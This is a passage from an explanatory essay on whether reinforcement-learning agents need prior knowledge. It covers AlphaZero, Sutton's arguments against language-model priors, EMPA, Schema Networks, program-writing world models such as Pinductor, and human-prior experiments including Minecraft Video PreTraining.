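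The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting expert moves, but AlphaGo Zero defeated it within 24 hours of training. The comparison puts human data at a disadvantage, because the second network only imitated people and did not also learn by playing games.

AlphaGo Master provides a fairer comparison. It used the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and had some hand-designed features. It beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. The researchers rated all these programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

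| Program | Human games and features | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| The same AlphaGo Zero network, without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master was rated 1,119 points higher than AlphaGo Lee while still using human games and features. Removing them accounts for at most the 327 points by which AlphaGo Zero surpassed AlphaGo Master, and some of those may be due to longer training. Human knowledge may have limited AlphaGo Master, but it didn't stop the program from becoming far better than any human. Search made a much bigger difference, as AlphaGo Zero's rating fell by 2,130 points without it.

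AlphaZero, a more general version, also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). DeepMind used the same algorithm for all three games and trained a separate network for each.

| Game | Program overtaken in training | Full training | Final match of 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 9 hours, 44 million games | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Elmo, in under 2 hours | 12 hours, 24 million games | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
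| Go | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours | 34 hours, 21 million games | 60 wins and 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its learning made up for a much smaller search. The training times are short only because 5,000 specialized chips generated the games in parallel. One chip would have needed five years to generate the chess games, and a person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play that many.

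### What Go provides and rich domains lack

DeepMind gave AlphaZero the exact rules of each game but no human strategies for playing it. Those rules were a perfect, hand-engineered world model, and AlphaZero used them to plan with great success.

The rules of Go also suit neural networks unusually well because they are the same everywhere on the board and in every orientation. AlphaGo Zero exploited this by training on rotated and reflected positions, although *The Bitter Lesson* lists symmetries among the things designers should not build in. AlphaZero still won without this extra training data, which supports Sutton's view.

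| What the method needs | Go | NetHack | Filing expense claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules to search with | Supplied | In the source code, but a player can't see most of the dungeon or take back a move | Nobody has written rules for how the company's staff will react |
| Unlimited practice | Against an opponent of equal strength | Fast, but the dungeon is as dangerous for a beginner as for an expert | Every attempt on the real website files a claim |
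| A clear winner | After at most 722 moves | Clear, but a beginner never gets that far | An accountant may object a week later |

Self-play is probably the hardest of these to replace. Even two random Go players produce a winner, so the network can learn from its first game, and its opponent then improves at the same rate as it does. A random NetHack player dies without a win to learn from. MuZero wasn't given the rules, but it still had an equal opponent and a clear result. For StarCraft, a more complex game, DeepMind went back to training on human games first when it built AlphaStar.

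Sutton's own side accepts this limit. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, list RL's successes in board games, video games and robotics, and then concede that such agents "did not leap the gap" from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended ones. (David Silver led the AlphaGo work and studied under Sutton.)

### Whether text can supply a prior

Sutton considers language models both a good and a bad example of his lesson, because they turned a huge amount of computation into ability but did so by absorbing human knowledge. He expects agents that learn from experience to overtake them. Companies hope to get past the limits of human text by generating synthetic data. Sutton called this "a big mistake" on the Sequoia Capital podcast, and Khurram Javed explained that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. For example, to train a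 drone that navigates by echo like a bat, a company would first need experts who knew what the right data looked like.

Patel said that pretraining gives agents a good prior, and asked Sutton why they couldn't start from a language model and then learn from experience. Sutton denied that pretraining gives them any prior.

1. Prior knowledge is an initial belief about the truth, so there must be a truth to check it against.
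2. RL has one. The right action is the one that leads to reward, and the right prediction is the one that comes true.
3. A language model learns what a person would say in a given situation. Because it has no goal, nothing that happens afterwards shows whether this was the right thing to say.
4. So whatever the model has learned, it isn't prior knowledge.

Patel objected that a model in training does predict the next token and learns from its errors. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. If someone asks the model how a user will react, it can answer, but the model won't change if the user reacts differently. Patel also pointed out that RL had given models the goal of solving mathematics problems, and that they had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton considers mathematics a special case because the program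 works out the consequences of known rules, whereas an agent in the physical world has to learn what its actions will do.

The third step is the weakest, because people write about consequences as well as opinions. A model that correctly predicts the next line of a story about someone hitting a floating eye has predicted what the eye does. An agent built on the model can also check such predictions by acting. If it expects the company to return a claim without a receipt, it can submit one and see whether it comes back. This doesn't answer Sutton's point about surprise, because a model with fixed weights will make the same mistake next month unless it has a note to correct it.

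The two sides also mean different things by "prior". Sutton means a belief that experience can confirm or refute, which fits his slogan in the Deep RL Course slides, "to know is to predict experience". Patel and Karpathy mean a starting point from which an agent succeeds often enough for RL to work. An initial entry of 0.1 for going right in the corridor is a prior in both senses, because it is an estimate of future reward. A habit of going right 90% of the time, copied from someone else, would be a prior only in Patel and Karpathy's sense. It would get the agent to the reward in about 5 moves instead of 20, but it isn't a belief about anything.

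Sutton doesn't keep to the strict sense himself. A few months before the interview, he and Silver wrote that "strong priors from human data reduced the reliance on exploration". In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that "there's nothing wrong with prior knowledge", and that it conflicts with learning only in practice, when people fond of existing knowledge dismiss learning. This position is easier to defend than the argument from ground truth, but unlike that argument, it doesn't rule out starting from a language model.

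Web Directions' *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* summarizes Patel's later reply that pretraining can do for agents what human games did for AlphaGo. He accepts that later systems may follow Sutton's vision. The comparison supports both positions, since AlphaGo became superhuman after starting from human games, and a program that started without them then beat it.

Karpathy accepts more of the criticism. According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), he agrees that human bias enters language models at every stage, from the choice of text to the design of rewards, and that the field has no single clean algorithm that can be left to learn from the world. But he doubts that AlphaZero or animals prove such an algorithm would work, because Go is a closed game and animals inherit a great deal from evolution. In a post that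 MarketNews reprinted, he calls pretraining "one candidate solution to the cold start problem", which is the long wait for a first success.

Sutton and Patel also disagreed about how people learn. Patel mentioned the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on Arctic hunters, who can't work out from first principles how to find, kill and safely prepare a seal, so they have to imitate their elders. Sutton called this a small addition to the trial and error that people share with squirrels. A child who hears the word "Paris" gets no example of how to move its own tongue to say it. This argument is good for muscle control but weaker for expense forms and NetHack, which people designed and which an agent can learn about from what people wrote.

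### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton are less critical of language models in their paper than Sutton was in the interview. They accept that human data gave agents a breadth that simulation never did, but argue that these agents lost the ability to discover things for themselves. They expect the next agents to learn mainly from experience and to differ from chatbots in four ways.

- They will live in a continuous stream of experience that lasts for months or years, instead of starting afresh with each conversation.
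- They will act through computers, sensors and robots as well as through dialogue.
- Their rewards will come from what happens, not from an expert's opinion of the action beforehand.
- They will plan with a world model that they keep correcting, instead of only imitating human reasoning.

The change in rewards matters most to Silver and Sutton's argument. An expert who rates cake recipes by reading them can reward only those they already appreciate, whereas someone who eats the cake can report that an odd-looking recipe turned out delicious. To keep an agent rewarded by outcomes useful, they suggest a second network that picks which measurements to reward, based on what the user wants. If the user's goal is "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the mixture if the user is unhappy.

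Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes formal proofs and was the first to reach medal standard at the Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 human-written proofs, then generated 100 million more from experience, using RL with a proof checker to grade them. But AlphaProof began with human proofs, as Patel recommends, and it worked in a domain with exact rules and a clear result.

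### The big world and Oak Lab

Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis implies that no starting point will be enough, whoever supplies it. Part of their argument is that the world contains other agents as complex as any the designers could build. Much of what an agent needs to know is also specific to its situation. For example, a new employee learns what a particular client likes, which nobody could have put in a training set. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pretraining as they want, but that he disagrees with stopping there.

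Ordinary deep networks struggle to keep learning because updating all their weights after each new experience tends to overwrite what they knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers it "totally curable" with two changes. The first is to give every weight its own learning rate, which the network also learns, so that most weights hardly move and old knowledge stays intact. The second is to keep adding units with random weights and see which prove useful, because a network loses its initial variety as it trains. Sutton and colleagues published a version of the second, continual backprop, in *Nature*. Javed doubts that anyone could add these methods to an existing language model, since the network has to learn its learning rates from the beginning.

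In 2026, Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the lab as focused on learning from experience instead of large data sets. They hope eventually to run a mind with a trillion parameters on 20 watts. Javed concedes that this is impossible with current memory chips, and that results will get worse before they get better. On the podcast, they presented a program for the next few years, not a finished agent. According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has left DeepMind to pursue a similar vision at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised a seed round of about $1 billion.

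Others expect continual learning to come more easily. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in 2025 that there was some evidence it is "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel disagrees with Sutton about much else but agrees that the lack of continual learning is a huge problem. The NetHack models that revised their own notes give some support to both views, since only one of the models improved much.

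But the lack of continual learning can't explain why older agents failed, because the NetHack networks and DreamerV3 updated their weights throughout training and learned from experience, as Sutton recommends. He attributes their limits to deep learning's poor generalization. Gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights, finds a solution to the problems the network has seen, and nothing in it favors a solution that will also work elsewhere. Sutton told Patel that when a network does generalize well, researchers have tinkered with it until it did. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him calling current methods "weak and inefficient". On this account, the older agents had the right source of knowledge but poor methods for learning from it. That would explain their failure, but it also means the main evidence for Sutton's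 alternative has to come from algorithms that are still under development.

Sutton's design for such an agent, which he presented in the NeurIPS talk *The Oak Architecture*, is model-based. The agent constructs a feature of its experience, sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about, and learns a policy for doing so. It then learns a model of what the policy leads to and plans with that model. In NetHack, it might notice stairs, practice reaching them, learn that doing so takes it to a new level and leaves it hungrier, and then plan in whole levels instead of single steps. Sutton believes nobody can say in advance which abstractions a given world will need, so his agent would have to find its own, unlike the Pitfall agent, which got its concept of touching a wall from three researchers.

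## The view that agents needed a few structured concepts

Many cognitive scientists see nothing wrong with giving an agent a concept such as touching a wall. They argue that people also start with such concepts, and learn quickly because they build everything else from them. On this view, the older agents started with the wrong concepts or could not extend the ones they had, and pretraining on vast amounts of text is only one possible remedy.

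### Why people learn games quickly

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) argues for this view using Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After 924 hours of practice, DeepMind's DQN, a network that applies Q-learning to the pixels of Atari games, scored less than 10% as much as a professional gamer who had practiced for about two hours. Later versions nearly caught up with the professional, but one of them was still close to random play after its first two hours. Two of the paper's authors matched the professional's score after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube and practicing for at most 20 minutes.

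Lake and colleagues attribute the difference to knowledge people have from infancy. Two-month-old babies already expect objects to persist, move along smooth paths and not pass through each other. Infants also expect other agents to have goals and pursue them efficiently. Someone who watches an expert play Frostbite sees a figure trying to get somewhere and avoiding birds, and can conclude that birds are dangerous without ever dying from one. The viewer soon has a causal model of the game and can also use it for goals the game doesn't reward, such as dying as quickly as possible or finishing with exactly 300 points. DQN would need retraining for each new goal.

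A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, because a person brings years of experience to the game and DQN starts from scratch. Lake and colleagues replied that this was their point: "People never start completely from scratch". They take no position on whether the starting concepts are innate or learned, so a network could in principle learn them from text or video. They disagree with supporters of pretraining about how much an agent needs to know in advance. If a few concepts are enough, and the agent can combine them freely, a small program with the right concepts should learn a new game about as fast as a person, without pretraining.

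### Schema Networks

An agent that has learned what causes what in one game should also be able to play an altered version without further practice. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, tested this on Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. (This is Tom Silver, not David Silver of AlphaGo.)

A schema is a small rule that predicts one fact about the next moment from a few facts about the present. For example, if the ball is moving down and touches the paddle, it will move up. All of a rule's conditions must hold for it to apply, but several rules can predict the same fact, and any one of them is enough. The agent learns by adding one rule at a time. A new rule must predict some event that the existing rules miss and make no false predictions about the recorded play. The agent then reduces the rule to as few conditions as possible.

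The agent plans backward from a reward. It looks for a rule that could produce the reward, then for rules that could bring about that rule's conditions, until it reaches an action it can take now. STRIPS also planned backward, but with rules that people had written.

Kansky and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 frames of a small version of Breakout and then tested it on altered games. They compared it with A3C, a model-free agent that had trained on 200,000 frames of the standard game.

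| Altered game | Schema Network | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 41.4 | 0.6 | 11.1 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 35.2 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| Bricks that reappear in new places | 21.4 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −0.1 | −39.4 | −17.5 |

Raising the paddle by a few pixels was enough to ruin A3C's policy. The last column is the most informative, because this version of A3C received much the same labels for balls, walls and paddle as the Schema Network did. The labels helped in two of the four games, but not enough to match the Schema Network. Object labels are evidently not enough unless the agent also learns rules about the objects and plans with them. But A3C had no world model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rules had to be symbolic. A neural network that learned to predict the ball's movement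 and planned with its predictions might also have coped with the higher paddle.

Breakout also suited the method because the ball and paddle moved without any randomness and the agent received perfect labels for everything on the screen.

### What EMPA starts with

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) described a more ambitious agent called EMPA, for Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent. It had to work out the rules of 90 different games. Two of its designers, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, had also worked on the Frostbite paper.

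EMPA doesn't see pixels. It receives a list of the objects on the screen, with the class and position of each, and learns when two of them collide. Its vocabulary for describing what they do comes from the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), a small language in which people write Atari-style games. EMPA uses part of it:

- An object can stay still, fly in a straight line, wander at random, or chase or avoid objects of another class.
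- When two objects touch, one of 14 types of effect can follow, such as pushing, destroying, picking up or teleporting. The effect may depend on what the player is carrying.
- The player wins or loses when the number of objects of some class falls to zero.

EMPA's starting information also includes which object it controls, whether that object can shoot, what it fires, and which objects are walls, but not the fact that walls block movement. EMPA has to learn how the other objects behave and how to win.

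### How it infers, explores and plans

A set of rules for a game is one choice from this menu for every class and every pair of classes. With ten classes, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets. EMPA compares them by Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{history}) \;\propto\; p(\text{history} \mid \theta)\; p(\theta)$$

Here θ is a candidate set of rules, and the history is everything EMPA has seen and done in the game. All candidates start with the same probability p(θ), so the most probable candidate is the one under which the observed history is most likely. Suppose a green square has moved one cell to the right twice in a row. A wandering object is equally likely to stay put or move in any of four directions, so it would do this one time in 25. An object flying to the right would do it every time, so that explanation is 25 times as probable.

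Collisions are even more informative. EMPA assumes that contact between two classes always has the same effect, so one collision is usually enough to determine the rule. If a door that used to block the player later lets it through, EMPA adds the smallest condition that explains the change, such as the player carrying a key.

Picking one set of rules out of 3.6 × 10³⁷ takes about 125 bits of information. Ten classes form only 45 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen collisions can supply most of that information. The designers' vocabulary thus makes the problem small enough to solve in minutes of play, whereas an agent that learned only from winning and losing would get at most one bit per attempt.

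EMPA seeks out those collisions by planning routes that bring together objects from each pair of classes it hasn't yet seen touch. After it picks something up, it tries its contacts again, since carrying a key, for example, can change what happens when it touches a door. If it finds that it can remove objects of some class, it also tries removing all of them, in case that wins the game.

The planner simulates sequences of actions under the most probable rules. It searches up to 1,000 simulated states for a long-term plan and doubles the limit when it repeatedly fails. Most of these states are nowhere near a win, so EMPA also gives credit for partial progress. If it infers that the game ends when no diamonds are left, it gives credit for each diamond collected and each step toward the nearest one. It works out what earns credit from the rules it has inferred, so nobody has to specify this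 for each game. EMPA plans again when its own position, or that of a dangerous object nearby, differs from its prediction, which limits the harm from errors in its model.

### Ninety games against people

Tsividis and colleagues recruited 300 people, each of whom played six games. The researchers showed every object as a plain colored block, so that nobody could recognize a key by its shape. They measured efficiency as the share of levels a player completed, multiplied by the number of levels completed per step.

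EMPA was more efficient than people in about two-thirds of the 90 games, and within a factor of ten of human efficiency in 79. DDQN, an improved version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. Rainbow did no better. In Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. DDQN took 250,000 steps to win the first two levels and had not won the other three after a million.

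These numbers make EMPA look somewhat better than it was. A factor of ten in either direction is a loose standard for matching people. The games also paused while EMPA chose each action, with up to 24 hours of computation allowed per game, but kept running while people thought. The deep RL agents were also bound to look bad, because people usually finished within 1,000 actions, when those agents were still acting almost entirely at random. Tsividis and colleagues make this last point too. They included deep RL to measure the value of human-like knowledge, not as a rival theory of how people learn.

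The researchers also removed parts of EMPA. When they replaced its planned exploration with occasional random actions, it failed about as many games as DDQN did, although it still had its vocabulary and its method of inferring rules. Removing the credit for partial progress also made it fail many games. These results cast some doubt on the claim that behavior is easy to produce once an agent has the right concepts. It was easy for EMPA because the designers had also specified how to explore and plan with those concepts.

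### Did EMPA have the answers in advance?

People wrote these games in VGDL, the same language EMPA uses to describe them, so the correct rules were nearly always among its candidates and it only had to eliminate the others. Tsividis and colleagues concede that they don't know how well EMPA's method would do in worlds that its vocabulary fits less neatly.

The result isn't trivial despite this objection, because one short vocabulary covered all 90 games, including variants that reversed the goal. In one version of Space Invaders, for example, the player wins by destroying the base that normally provides protection. A few concepts can evidently describe many games within a family built from them. But EMPA can't add to its vocabulary. Objects in its models can move by themselves, but all other changes require contact, so it can't represent a NetHack character who grows hungry or prays. A person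 would have to add these things, just as Diuk and colleagues had to add new relations for each new kind of interaction. EMPA therefore has one of the faults that supporters of this view see in the older agents.

*Efficient Exploration and Discriminative World Model Learning with an Object-Centric Abstraction* (GX-Chen, Marino and Fergus, 2025) came closer to a rich domain by using MiniHack, a collection of small tasks made from parts of NetHack. Its agents received a list of the items in view and the status of each, such as "potion, in inventory". They also had ready-made skills for changing an item's status, so they could choose "pick up the potion" instead of a series of keystrokes.

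With this list and these skills, all the RL methods they tried reached reasonable scores. Most methods that chose single keystrokes did not, in some cases even after 50 million steps. The researchers' own world model, which predicts only whether a proposed change to an item will succeed, needed about a tenth as much experience as DreamerV3 given the same list and skills. DreamerV3 was also poor at reusing what it learned. After 200,000 frames of free practice with the objects, it still earned no meaningful reward in the time allowed for the actual tasks.

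This is good evidence that the right description can matter more than the learning algorithm. It is weaker evidence about concepts in particular, because the agents also received skills. Someone still had to decide that potions and being in the inventory were worth representing.

### World models that language models write

Language models can also make such decisions. In recent work, a language model writes the world model as an ordinary computer program, usually in a loop of four steps.

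1. Propose. The language model reads a description of the environment, some recorded play, or both. It writes a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state and the reward.
2. Run. A computer runs the program on situations from the recordings.
3. Compare. The software checks the program's predictions against what happened.
4. Repair. The language model receives the mismatches and revises the program, and the loop repeats.

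Suppose the first version of the program has the rule that "forward" moves the agent one cell, but a recording shows the agent facing a wall and not moving. The language model can then add "unless there is a wall ahead", which fixes the prediction for every wall. Once the program predicts well enough, a planner searches with it, much as STRIPS searched with its operators.

WorldCoder, an agent from 2024, follows this pattern. Its language model also chooses how to represent the state but is not used to simulate the world afterwards, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so looking ahead takes little compute. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), WorldCoder can move to a new environment by editing its program instead of starting again. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) added a search through many versions of a program for those that best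 fit the recordings. This rewriting is expensive, and *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists the cost of running the language model as a practical drawback.

*PoE-World* (2025) combines many small programs instead of writing one large one. It was tested on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that early deep RL agents did far worse than people. Although the only demonstration it received never scored a point, its planner was the only method tested that earned a positive reward, both in the original game and in a version with the objects rearranged. That reward came from collecting one key, so the agent was still far from finishing the game.

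*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns the plain-English rules of board and card games into a Python simulator, which a program then uses to search ahead. AlphaZero's designers had to supply the game rules by hand. The survey also covers AutoWebWorld, which represents web environments as sets of states with definite transitions between them.

These systems are a good test of the competing explanations because they keep the symbolic form of the older models but get their concepts from a language model instead of a few designers. The language model's programs should do much better than the older models if the trouble was that a few designers could never supply enough concepts, but no better if explicit rules about objects are the wrong way to represent a complicated world. The test is imperfect because Python is also far more flexible than VGDL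 and lets the language model define any new concept.

### Lava and Four Rooms

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, May 2026) comes close to isolating the language model's contribution. It introduces Pinductor, which writes programs for worlds the agent can only partly see. Most of the paper's tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which the agent sees a three-by-three patch of cells. In Lava, the agent has to find the one gap in a wall of lava, and in Four Rooms it has to find a goal in another room.

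The language model receives a short description of the task, a list of object types and actions, and ten recorded attempts, some of which failed. It writes four functions that define how the world can start, what each action changes, what the agent sees, and when the agent gets a reward.

Checking these functions is difficult because the recordings never show the true state. Pinductor therefore starts with ten guesses about the state and moves each one forward with the program. It then weights each guess by how well the predicted view matches the recorded one:

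$$w \;\propto\; e^{-d/0.2}, \qquad d \approx -3\ln r$$

Here r is the share of visible cells that the guess got right, and a wrong direction or a wrong carried object adds 1 to d. The agent sees eight cells besides its own. A guess with one wrong cell has 0.13 times the weight of a guess with none, and a guess with two wrong cells has 0.013 times that weight. A program scores well if its guesses stay close to what the agent saw. To repair the program, the language model receives the worst mismatches and situations where earlier versions of the program disagree. A planner then uses the program to play three attempts, with more repairs after each one.

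| Share of attempts won | Lava | Four Rooms | Unlock | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model picks the actions itself | 10% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| One program, no repairs | 8% | 5% | 11% | 49% |
| Pinductor | 83% | 80% | 53% | 60% |
| Correct hand-written program, same planner | 90% | 80% | 100% | 97% |
| DreamerV3, same recordings and 1,000 attempts | 39% | 91% | 87% | 75% |

In Unlock, the agent has to find a key and open a door. In Blocks, it has to stack six blocks in order while seeing only one stack at a time.

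Pinductor practiced for only three attempts, compared with DreamerV3's thousand. DreamerV3 never won at any of these four tasks without the recordings, but it beat Pinductor at three of them when it had the recordings, so the programs' clearest advantage is that they need little practice. The same language model played poorly when it chose actions directly, and it never won on Lava even when it was given the whole map. Its knowledge of lava became useful only after it had written that knowledge down as rules and a planner had searched with them.

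Six and colleagues also changed the language model while keeping everything else the same, including the symbolic form, the recordings and the planner. When they replaced their usual Qwen 3.6 Plus with the much smaller Qwen3 14B, the win rate fell from 83% to 10% on Lava and from 53% to zero on Unlock. The difference must come from what the language models had learned beforehand, though some of it may be programming skill rather than concepts. This supports the use of structured models, but not the idea that a few concepts are enough, because the language model that worked could draw on everything it had learned in pretraining.

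### What the repairs fixed

The jumps from 8% to 83% and from 5% to 80% don't isolate the effect of correcting programs with data, because Pinductor also tries several candidates and acts in the environment between repairs. On Four Rooms, 40 of 49 first drafts already had exactly the right rules for movement, views and rewards. Six and colleagues blame the remaining failures on the tracking of guesses and on the planner, yet the correct hand-written program won 80% of the time with the same tracking and planner. The function for how the world can start seems a likelier cause, and their check of the drafts did not cover it.

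On Lava, the rules themselves did improve. Only 5 of 50 first drafts were exactly right, compared with 5 of the 10 final programs. The other five final programs treated lava as a barrier the agent can't enter, whereas in the real task entering it ends the attempt. A planner avoids lava either way, so these programs earned almost as much reward as the correct ones.

A similar mistake occurred in Blocks. The gripper moves along a row of three stacks and stops at either end, but in some programs it reappeared at the opposite end. The planner kept trying to use this nonexistent shortcut, and no attempt with such a program earned any reward. Attempts with a correct program did as well as those with the hand-written one. A planner can therefore exploit errors in a program just as it can in a neural network. Learning during play didn't reliably help, since three runs that began with correct rules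 later picked up the mistake, and only one of them got rid of it.

### Recall of familiar environments

A language model's pretraining data may also have included these environments, because MiniGrid's code has been public since 2018. When Six and colleagues replaced the informative names in the prompt with neutral labels, Pinductor's performance fell, but the language model's output still mentioned MiniGrid by name in 48 of 50 runs. When they instead left out the task description, the reward on Lava dropped to zero.

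They wrote their own version of Blocks, so no language model could have seen it, but block-stacking puzzles have been a standard exercise in AI for decades. Their recordings never showed the gripper pushing against the end of the row, so a program that stops it there and one that wraps it around fit the data equally well. Eight of ten runs still had the right rule before any play began. The language model must have relied on an expectation about how such things usually work. A good prior should provide this kind of expectation, but memory of similar puzzles would produce the same result.

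One experiment partly separated the two. The researchers showed the language model only sequences of actions and observations, with no names, description or rewards, and asked what kind of world had produced them. In most runs on Unlock, it identified the key, the locked door and the action that opens the door. On Blocks, it identified the stacks and the gripper every time. It never recognized Minesweeper, although the game was surely in its training data, and one of its guesses was a card-matching game.

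## What happens when prior knowledge is added or removed

The tests of Pinductor couldn't fully separate what the language model understood from what it remembered. A more direct test of how much prior knowledge matters is to keep the learning algorithm the same, add or hide knowledge, and measure how quickly the agent learns. If the older agents failed for lack of concepts, the difference in speed should be large. If Sutton is right, knowledge from people should help an agent early on but may limit it later. If agents needed only a few structured concepts, losing the idea of an object should slow learning more than losing the fact that keys open doors.

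A large difference doesn't prove that concepts caused it. Prior knowledge can also improve exploration by making the agent more likely to try useful actions, or give a network starting weights that are easier to train. In the corridor, starting the entries for "right" at 0.1 gave the agent no concepts, but it cut the first attempt from 20 moves to four.

### Hiding knowledge from people

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested how people play when they can't use some of their prior knowledge. They built a browser game in which a figure climbs ladders between platforms, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and takes it to a door. They didn't tell players the goal. They then made other versions, most of which changed only how the game looked, and had 120 people play each one.

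| What the researchers changed | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders became plain colored blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Objects got misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks, plus dummy blocks everywhere else on the platforms | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
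| The same, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Climbing a ladder took an unusual series of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| All the visual clues above were hidden at once | 20 minutes | 40 |

Nearly everyone who played the original game fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both colored blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Rotating the game so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys, raised the time to finish to about three minutes. So many people gave up on the hardest version that the researchers more than doubled the pay to encourage players to finish. The 20-minute average for that version therefore probably understates its difficulty.

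Dubey and colleagues conclude that general ideas matter more than specific facts. The most important ideas for players were that things that stand out are worth visiting and that things that look alike behave alike. This would support the view that agents needed a few structured concepts, but the ranking is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers hid objects only in a version of the game that had already hidden their meaning. Hiding the meaning multiplied the time players took by 2.4, and also hiding the objects multiplied it by another 1.8. By that measure, knowing what a key is for mattered more than knowing where the objects were.

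To check that the altered games weren't simply harder to see, the researchers also trained an RL agent on similar versions of a smaller game, since the full one was too hard for it. The agent got an extra reward for reaching situations it couldn't yet predict. Hiding meaning, objects or climbable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent, which is unsurprising because it had no such knowledge to lose. It took nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike. The agent's convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors everywhere on the screen, so its designers had in effect built in the assumption that things that look alike behave alike.

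People's speed therefore depends heavily on what they know before they start, but the knowledge removed by hiding visual clues explains only part of their advantage over the agent. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the agent about 4 million, more than 1,000 times as many. Hiding all the visual clues in the larger game made people take 11 times as long. At the same rate of key presses, the 20 minutes they took is about 60,000 presses, less than a fiftieth of what the agent needed for the smaller, easier game. These players still knew that games have goals, that things fall and what arrow keys do, and many reported that they had won by memorizing the route. Some of the remaining difference may come from better learning rather than more knowledge.

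Prior knowledge could also be a handicap. In another small game, 30 people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game, so they missed rewards hidden in the empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Adding recordings of human play

OpenAI ran the opposite experiment in Minecraft. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a network on the many hours of Minecraft play posted online, but the videos don't show which keys the players pressed. They solved this in three steps.

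1. Pay people to play while a program records their keys and mouse movements. Train a network on about 2,000 hours of these recordings to work out each action from the frames before and after it.
2. Use this network to label about 70,000 hours of online video with actions.
3. Train a second network to predict the player's next action from past frames alone. This network is a policy that imitates people.

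They then used RL to teach agents to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. The agents used the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls and received a reward for each item along the way. Training took 1.3 million attempts, or more than 20 years of play. The training runs differed only in their starting point and one safeguard.

| Start of RL | Total reward | How far the agent got |
|---|---|---|
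| Random weights | Almost none | A few sticks; never collected logs reliably |
| Imitation of all the videos | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| The same, then more imitation of beginners' videos | 25 | A diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of attempts |

The best agent collected diamonds in almost 20% of its attempts, compared with 15% for experienced people given the same goal, though people made the diamond pickaxe more often.

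This is one of the largest effects of a prior in the literature, but it is weaker evidence that agents lacked concepts than it first appears, because the network learned both a concept and a habit from the videos. To predict that a player will walk up to a tree and hold down the mouse button, it needs some internal variable for trees. It also learns to hold down the button. Collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, and an agent that attacks half the time at random will manage this about once in a billion billion tries, however well it recognizes trees.

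Two details suggest that much of the benefit came from habits. The beginners' videos were a subset of the 70,000 hours, so the network had already trained on them. The extra imitation improved the agent's existing skills before RL but added no new ones, yet it nearly doubled the reward that RL could reach. Without it, the agent never learned to smelt iron, although its training videos included people using furnaces. Baker and colleagues think the agent was too unlikely to smelt its first ingot, which would have left RL with nothing to reinforce.

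As a safeguard, training also penalized the agent for moving too far from the imitation policy. When the researchers removed this penalty, the agent that had otherwise done best stalled after 100,000 attempts and never got past crafting tables, apparently because it forgot later skills while practicing the early ones.

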